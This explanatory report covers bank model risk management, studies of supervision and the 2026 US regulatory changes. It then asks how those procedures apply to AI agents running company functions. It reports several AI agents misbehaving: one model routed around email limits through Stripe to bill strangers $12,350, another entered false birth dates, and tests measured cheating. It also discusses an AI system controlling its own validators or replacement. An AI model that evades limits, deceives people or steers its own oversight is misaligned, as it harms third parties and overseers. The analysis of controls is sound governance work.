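| Managers keep extending the deadlines for findings | The repair depends on a supplier | Original deadlines and the name behind each extension |
| The inventory stays the same length while software spending grows | New tools replace old ones | Results of a completeness test |
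| Findings concern only paperwork | The models are simple and well tested | A report that disputes an assumption |
| The board never receives bad news | It was a good year | The incident log for the same period |

A perfect approval record is hard to explain by luck. If critical reviewers would send back one model in ten, the chance of 60 models in a row passing is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. But the number of rejections is a poor target, because validators who know that auditors count rejections can reject a few unimportant models.

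Deadline extensions can hide a backlog in the board's report. If a bank gives a finding a 90-day deadline and extends the deadline three times by 90 days, the finding can stay open for almost a year without being overdue. The average age of open findings, counted from the day validators raised them, would show the delay.

### What studies of banks have found

The best-known study in favor of strong risk departments is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They scored more than seventy large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended partly on whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

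Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next. The study also compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies but does not rule out that a newly cautious board both promoted its risk officer and made safer loans. The score also does not measure whether anyone validated the models.

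Studies of the models themselves are less encouraging. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). New rules let these banks calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of default risk. The banks moved their loans to the new system gradually, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules.

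In the 2016 working-paper version, the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than other loans but required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated. Supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them, but this did not prevent the bias. An auditor could look for the same pattern by comparing a bank's risk estimates with the interest rates it charges.

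In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar pattern in the US by using loans that several banks make jointly. Each bank estimates the same borrower's chance of default, so the estimates should be close, but banks with less capital gave lower ones. Across a bank's whole portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to improve its main capital ratio by as much as 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

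Trading models have the same weakness. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its value-at-risk figure more often in the next quarter. The figures were therefore least reliable after a fall in equity, when supervisors most needed them.

The evidence that outside inspection works is better. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of capital models at 65 banks. The corrections it ordered added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets those models calculated. The banks had already validated the models, so the inspectors evidently found faults that validators had missed or tolerated. However, higher figures are not always more accurate, and the central bank was reporting on its own project.

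Federal Reserve examiners spend extra time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares these banks with similar ones that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that received more attention had safer loans and steadier results, and they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others.

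No published study appears to isolate the effect of model risk management. Validation reports are confidential, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC applied the 2011 guidance to all their banks at once, which left no comparison group. Researchers at the agencies have access to the examination records, so they could compare banks just above and just below the FDIC's 2017 threshold of $1 billion, or study the effect of withdrawing the guidance in 2026. For now, the case for the procedure rests on documented failures and on evidence about risk departments and supervision in general.

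### How examiners enforced the old guidance

Examiners mostly enforced the 2011 guidance in private. An examiner who found an incomplete inventory or weak validation could issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal criticism that the bank's board had to answer. If it did not fix the problem, the agency could lower the bank's confidential rating, restrict the bank's growth or impose a public order. After the London Whale losses, the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million.

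Supervisors could also penalize banks for weak models through the annual stress tests. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to raise its dividend and buy back shares, although the bank had enough capital to pass the numerical test. One reason was that Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its foreign business. The rejection delayed higher payouts to shareholders, which gave directors a strong reason to fix the forecasting.

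Formal criticism did not always lead banks to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had identified many of the problems but had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

The legal status of the old guidance was also disputed. In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. According to American Banker's *GAO finds Obama-era Fed guidance should have been issued as rules*, five Republican senators had questioned four Federal Reserve letters.

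GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that the guidance was a rule because the Federal Reserve had issued it, it concerned banks' future conduct, and it set out expectations under the agency's power to supervise. GAO decided that the exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders did not apply, because the guidance could lead banks to change how they ran their core business. The Federal Reserve had never submitted the guidance to Congress.

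GAO's decision concerned Congress's right to review the guidance and gave examiners no extra power over banks. GAO answered the Federal Reserve's argument that the guidance was not binding by saying that non-binding documents can still be rules under this law. The opinion piece in American Banker therefore overstates the decision by describing it as a finding that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label."

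### What examiners can still do

Since April 2026, examiners have been able to act on poor model risk management only when they find a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed those grounds on 27 August, when they directed examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts this focus with the agencies' earlier attention to process and documentation.

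According to *FinReg Focus*, from the consultancy Forvis Mazars, examiners can now issue a Matter Requiring Attention only if a bank has broken a banking-related law or behaved imprudently. Imprudent behavior counts only if it has caused material financial harm, could reasonably be expected to cause it, or could present a material risk to the fund that insures deposits. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, examiners must meet a higher standard and show that harm is "likely".

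Suppose a bank is late validating a credit score and misses a fault that costs it $68,000 a month, or about $800,000 a year. If the bank earns $400 million a year, the loss is 0.2% of its profit, and an examiner would struggle to call it material. If the same score illegally discriminates against some applicants, the examiner can act regardless of the size of the loss. Weak documentation can still be grounds for action when it creates a material risk, but the examiner would have to show the connection.

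Most signs of an empty procedure are faults of process, which an examiner can see before a bank loses money. OCC and FDIC examiners now find these faults the hardest to criticize. Banks have to deal with the smaller risks themselves, as Sanneh (2026) puts it in the title of *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*. That makes internal audit more important, even though the agencies now treat it as optional in model risk management.

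Examiners can still ask questions. Since June 2026, according to PYMNTS, they have asked banks about AI kill switches, whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, and whether suppliers' subcontractors met the bank's own standards. The stated purpose was only to understand how banks use AI. A bank that can't answer still learns where its knowledge falls short, and its examiner may look more closely next time.

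State supervisors have gone further with their September 2026 examination guide. It covers both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to an announcement by their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, carried by Targeted News Service. The guide also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, AI oversight was becoming part of routine state supervision.

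Michigan acted earlier, issuing a bulletin in January 2026 with detailed expectations for governance, risk management and oversight of AI, according to Grant Thornton's *Why financial service providers need an AI systems program*. States supervise most American banks, but the four largest all have national charters, so the OCC is their main supervisor.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to step in and move federal policy in the opposite direction from the agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year. The attorneys general object that federal expectations for the newest systems are missing, whereas the senators objected in 2019 that the Federal Reserve had imposed expectations on banks without sending them to Congress.

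Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favors a lighter approach to low-risk AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). Examiners could still check high-risk systems closely, but they would first have to know which systems are high-risk.

### The banks' case against the old regime

Banks complained that the old guidance was expensive and delayed useful technology. The American Bankers Association, their largest trade group, welcomed the 2026 text for leaving room for responsible innovation. Even the critical piece in American Banker says that rigidly applying rules made for statistical models to language models created uncertainty and slowed thoughtful adoption.

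Delaying a model can cost a bank far more than validating it. Suppose a new fraud model would prevent $200,000 more fraud a month than the old one. Validating it takes four months and $60,000 of staff time, so the total cost is $860,000, including $800,000 of fraud that the new model would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that validators will catch a fault that would have cost $5 million, the expected saving is $500,000, and the bank would be better off skipping the validation. At a 20% chance, the expected saving is $1 million and the validation is worthwhile.

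In the same example, shortening validation to two months would lower its total cost to $460,000 and make it worthwhile even at a 10% chance. The bank could also reduce the cost by using the new model on small payments during validation. Banks therefore have a good argument for validating faster and for validating unimportant models less, but a weaker one for exempting powerful new systems, where serious faults are more likely.

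A bank deciding how much model validation to do also leaves out losses that fall on others. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the deposit insurance fund bore part of the cost, and other banks had to replenish it. The main economic argument for examiners is that managers who weigh only the bank's own costs will choose too little validation. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of AI when guidance is missing. That is true, but a bank under pressure to cut costs may not do so unless examiners check.

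### Who checks outside banking

Insurance comes closest to the banking arrangement. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a template bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin calls for each insurer to have a written program for its AI systems, run by senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees. Regulators can ask for the program's documents, including records of testing and checks on suppliers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (August 2026) described regulators moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file."

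Companies in most other industries have only voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A company can use the framework to write a sensible policy, but NIST does not inspect anyone, and a company that stops following the framework does not have to tell anyone.

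The US Treasury has released a version of the NIST framework for financial companies, which TCM Bank's *Treasury releases two AI resources* describes as a set of practical tools for evaluating uses of AI and managing their risks. Like the NIST framework, the Treasury version is voluntary, but JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* predicts that regulators, auditors and boards will use it as a reference point. A voluntary standard is harder to ignore when someone with power asks about it, and financial companies already have regulators who might ask, whereas most retailers and manufacturers do not.

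The federal government's AI inventories show that lists can end up incomplete or inaccurate when no examiner can penalize the people who keep them. A presidential order of December 2020 required agencies to list their uses of AI. Three years later, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, but only five had provided complete information on each use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their lists.

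In July 2025 GAO reported that the AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. GAO can publish findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order an agency to stop using a system. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop using high-impact AI that failed to meet minimum safeguards. But it also let each agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for promoting AI, waive those safeguards.

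Insurance companies could take over part of the examiner's role, because an insurer that pays for a client's AI mistakes has a reason to inspect the client's controls. But some may exclude these losses from their policies, which would remove that reason. According to American Banker, since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

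The board of an ordinary company would therefore have to arrange its own examination. It could hire a reviewer who chooses which systems to inspect, takes records directly from the company's computers and reports to a committee of the board. Managers could still persuade the board to cancel the contract after a bad report. A bank could prevent this by requiring a yearly review, and a copy of the report, as a condition of its loan to the company.

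## Applying the whole procedure to an AI system that runs company functions

A board that lets an AI system set prices or buy supplies has to decide how much of the bank procedure still applies. Some bankers and former regulators think existing methods cover much of what is needed. Critics doubt that rules written for single models can control agents that take actions, including actions based on each other's work.

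### Who thinks the method extends

Patrick Harker, a professor at the Wharton School, was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) notes that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association had earlier called the existing federal framework "well-positioned to accommodate AI", though its members had an interest in avoiding new rules. In a July 2026 Federal Reserve speech, Michelle Bowman said banks were already successfully managing the risks of AI.

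There is a good case for applying the whole procedure to an AI system that runs company functions, because most of the steps don't depend on what a system produces. A company can list a system, name an owner, have independent staff test it and report the results to the board, whether the system returns a number or sends a payment. Banks have also long validated fraud scores that block card payments automatically, so the procedure already covers some systems that act on their estimates. And companies already control people whose reasoning they can't inspect, by limiting what each may spend, separating their duties and auditing the results.

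The opinion piece in American Banker objects that the 2011 guidance governed individual models, each with an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a flawed decision spreads. The piece cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The finding doesn't show how often such faults occur, but a monthly review would be far too slow to contain one that spreads this fast.

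Critics could add that validators can list a credit-scoring model's inputs in advance and test the whole range of each. An agent with a browser, an email account and a bank card finds its own inputs, and may end up in a situation nobody thought to test.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. The same opinion piece predicts that examiners will ask banks what effective challenge they have for agents, so it would keep that part of the procedure. They disagree about whether validators can work fast enough to keep up with a system that changes every few weeks, and whether anyone can catch a bad decision before other decisions build on it.

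### AI systems that have run small businesses

Most public evidence on AI systems as managers comes from very small businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a shop, a small refrigerator and some baskets, in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee questioned its staff discount because nearly all its customers were staff. The model then announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

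A follow-up that December, also called *Project Vend* (2025), reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks with losses. One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, because both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, a kind American law has banned since 1958, neither agent objected, and another employee stopped the deal.

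Boards can take encouragement from this trial's checklist, a written procedure that improved the shopkeeper's decisions. A supervisor built on the same model, by contrast, may have made them worse.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Andon Labs gave one agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and a $100,000 budget. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* adds that Luna controlled stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* summarized a newspaper's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

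Luna also handled the best-known dismissal by an AI manager, that of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had forgotten the policy it had written and people had to remind it. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision.

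An agent based on Google's Gemini has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements competently. But in its first month or so it spent more than $16,000 and made only $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and Andon Labs explained that the agent forgets past orders once they no longer fit in the text it can process at one time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the agent's order of 120 eggs, which it placed although the café has no stove. By November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn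 a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Validators who test one decision at a time would miss much of this. For example, an order for gloves can seem sensible on its own but not when compared with the previous week's order.

### Two short trials with newer models

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they earned nothing from customers, sent 2,797 emails and used about $2,800 worth of computing. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached its limits on outgoing email, it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to the recipient. The limits worked as designed but did not cover emails sent by Stripe. Qwen billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and staff halted the run and voided the invoices after people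 complained.

In the latest trial, from December 2026, AI models ran 15 online businesses, all of which lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses ranging from $18 to $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. The losses alone prove little, because few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either.

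A board that judged the three models only by profit would choose OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which turned customers away. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little and sold nothing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business after heavy advertising. Google's Gemini 4 Neon needed the least help from people but twice entered a false birth date on a sign-up form.

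Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to approve a system on simulated results alone.

### Larger companies

Much less is public about larger companies. FIS, which supplies software to banks, announced in May 2026 that it was building an agent with Anthropic to speed up investigations of financial crime, according to the newsletter writer Meghji. Two banks, BMO and Amalgamated, were involved in development, and FIS planned to work next on credit decisions, fraud and customer onboarding. Its competitor Fiserv announced a similar collaboration with OpenAI ten days later.

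These agents take over tasks within a department, but no large company appears to have published results for an AI system that runs a whole function, such as purchasing. That may change soon. A Deloitte report cited in American Banker found that almost three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

### An invented retailer with three validators

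The company and figures in this example are invented. A retailer with 60 stores buys one AI system to run purchasing, pricing and staffing. The system makes 40,000 decisions a month: 12,000 orders to suppliers, 25,000 price changes and 3,000 changes to work schedules. The retailer copies the bank procedure and hires three validators, who together work 4,800 hours a year. A full validation of one function takes 400 hours.

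The supplier updates the system every six weeks, or between eight and nine times a year. Validating all three functions after each update would mean about 26 validations a year, or 10,400 hours of work. The retailer can't do this, but it has other options.

| Plan | Full validations | Partial validations | Hours needed | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate every update in full | 26 | 0 | 10,400 | None (5,600 short) |
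| Accept two updates a year and skip the rest | 6 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Validate two updates in full and the rest in part | 6 | 20 | 4,000 | 800 |

The second plan leaves the retailer with an old system. The validators together work about 92 hours a week, so the 1,200 hours for one update take them 13 weeks. By the time they approve a version, the supplier has released two more. The retailer then uses the approved version for 26 weeks, until the next one is approved. It is six updates behind by the end of that period, and about four behind on average.

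Suppose the retailer buys $60 million of goods a year and each update would save it 0.1% of that, or $60,000 a year. Being four updates behind costs it $240,000 a year. Validating every update would take another 5,600 hours, or four more validators, who would cost $600,000 at $150,000 each. Hiring them would pay only if the average update saved more than 0.25% of purchases.

Old versions can also be less safe. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so a company that skipped that update would have kept the model that cheated more for months. As with the bank's payments agent, security fixes need a faster approval route, and the supplier has to let the company keep using old versions.

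Under the third plan, the validators spend 80 hours per function on each of the other updates. They rerun the standard tests and closely examine what the supplier says it has changed. This keeps the system current but relies on the supplier's description of the changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model to improve pricing, staffing decisions may change too. A fault that affects one decision in 500 would cause 80 bad decisions a month, but a rerun of 200 test cases has only about a 33% chance of including a case that triggers it (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰).

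The choice between these plans depends mostly on how the supplier handles updates. If it publishes detailed notes and lets customers test a new version beside the old one, partial validation is reasonable. If it changes the system without notice, the retailer is better off using two versions a year that its validators have tested properly.

### What a random sample catches

Between validations, the validators can review actual decisions. Suppose 40 of the system's 40,000 decisions each month (0.1%) are seriously wrong. If the validators review a random 1% of all decisions, or 400, and recognize every serious error in the sample, their chance of finding at least one is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If they recognize only half of the serious errors they see, the chance falls to 18%.

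Reviewing the sample takes 800 hours a year at ten minutes per decision. It is still worth doing because it measures how often the system makes serious errors. After a year the validators will have reviewed 4,800 decisions and found about five such errors, which would put the true rate between 0.03% and 0.24%. But the system will have made 480 of them by then, so the reviews hardly reduce the damage.

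Choosing decisions by their consequences changes this. Suppose 400 decisions a month can be identified in advance as consequential, such as large orders, steep price changes and dismissals. Suppose also that serious errors are more common among them because these decisions are harder.

| | 400 most consequential decisions | 39,600 other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a month | 4 | 36 |
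| Average cost of an error | $50,000 | $500 |
| Total cost a month | $200,000 | $18,000 |

A random 1% sample would include 1% of these losses, or $2,180 a month on average. Reviewing the 400 most consequential decisions before they take effect would cover $200,000. Even if errors were no more common in that group than elsewhere, the review would cover about $20,000 a month, compared with about $400 for the random sample.

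The reviews also take longer, because nobody can judge a large supply contract in ten minutes. At half an hour each, 400 reviews a month would take 2,400 hours a year and use up all the time the validators have left after two updates. It makes more sense for experienced buyers and store managers to approve these decisions, which need commercial judgment, while the validators continue with the random sample.

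Targeted review can also miss problems that are spread across many decisions. If the threshold for review is $10,000, ten orders of $9,000 to the same supplier avoid review, so the threshold has to apply to the monthly total for each supplier. Similarly, one fewer shift for one employee is trivial, but if the system regularly gives fewer shifts to employees over 50, the retailer may be breaking the law. To find this pattern, the validators have to compare totals for groups of employees, which they can do in a day with the payroll records.

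### When one function acts on another's mistake

The retailer's three functions use each other's results, which is the situation the critics worry about. Suppose the retailer buys a product for $8 and sells 1,000 a week at $10. The pricing function misreads a competitor's offer and cuts the price to $7.50, and sales triple. The purchasing function correctly forecasts the demand and orders 3,000 a week, and the staffing function schedules extra people to handle the deliveries. Before wages, the retailer goes from earning $2,000 a week on the product to losing $1,500.

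Validators who tested purchasing and staffing separately would find accurate forecasts and sensible schedules, and even the sales figures would look excellent. The company would catch the loss only if someone followed the product through all three functions, or if a simple rule outside the system blocked any price below cost.

A joint test of the three functions would address this directly. It would take another 400 hours per update, which would raise the validation time for two updates a year to 3,200 hours and delay each approval by about four weeks. The random sample would bring the total to 4,000 of the validators' 4,800 hours. They need the remaining 800 to follow up on what they find, so they would have no time for partial validations of the other updates. AI validators could do some of the work, provided they don't tend to miss the same errors as the system.

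### The steps in order

| Step | Verdict for the retailer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Workable with changes | The board has to name an executive for work that managers no longer do themselves. |
| List the system | Workable | One entry for the system and one for each function are enough. |
| Rank it by risk | Workable with changes | The rank has to depend on what the system may do without approval. |
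| Check conceptual soundness | Failing | Neither the retailer nor the supplier can fully explain how the system reaches a decision. |
| Test it before use | Workable with changes | The tests have to cover months of connected decisions and all three functions together. |
| Compare decisions with results | Workable with changes | The system has to record a forecast with each decision, and large, rare decisions will still give too few results. |
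| Validate every update | Failing | The work would take more than twice the hours available. |
| Challenge it independently | Workable with changes | The system must have no control over the validators' time, pay or tools. |
| Report to the board | Workable | The head of validation can put losses, late validations and open findings on one page. |
| Limit its use | Workable with changes | The limits have to cover results, such as total spending, and sit in software that the system can't alter. |
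| Withdraw it | Workable with changes | The retailer needs trained people and a simpler way to run the stores. |
| Audit the procedure | Workable | Auditors can compare the system's logs with bank, payroll and till records. |
| Undergo outside examination | Failing | No examiner visits an ordinary retailer. |

The retailer can repair the failure in outside examination by hiring a reviewer, and it can avoid the failure in validation by accepting fewer updates. It cannot remedy the third failure, the lack of an explanation. It can only limit the damage, for example by requiring a manager's approval before any price rises by more than 10% in a day.

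Independent challenge needs unusual care here because the retailer has handed staffing and purchasing to the system. The system would normally schedule the validators along with other staff, and could move one of them to a busy store for the holidays. It would also choose the outside reviewer, and in a few years it might choose its own replacement. Before the first day of use, the retailer has to make sure the system has no control over the validators, the auditors or any contract for checking or replacing it.

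The limits have to be equally concrete. Qwen's invoices show why a cap on one tool is not enough. If the retailer wants to cap its supplier commitments at $6 million a month, the cap must cover orders, contracts, deposits and anything else that commits the retailer to pay, whichever program the system uses.

Withdrawing the system is the most expensive step to prepare for. At five minutes per decision, people would need more than 3,300 hours a month to do its work, or 25 full-time employees. The retailer could manage for a few weeks with five employees if it froze most prices, repeated last month's orders and schedules, and had people handle only the exceptions. Those five could also do the 2,400 hours of reviews each year, which would keep them in practice.

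At $50 an hour, the 25 employees would cost $2 million a year. The five who stay cost $400,000 and the three validators $450,000, so the retailer saves $1.15 million before it pays the supplier. If the system's annual fee and extra mistakes cost more than that, the retailer would do better to keep its managers.
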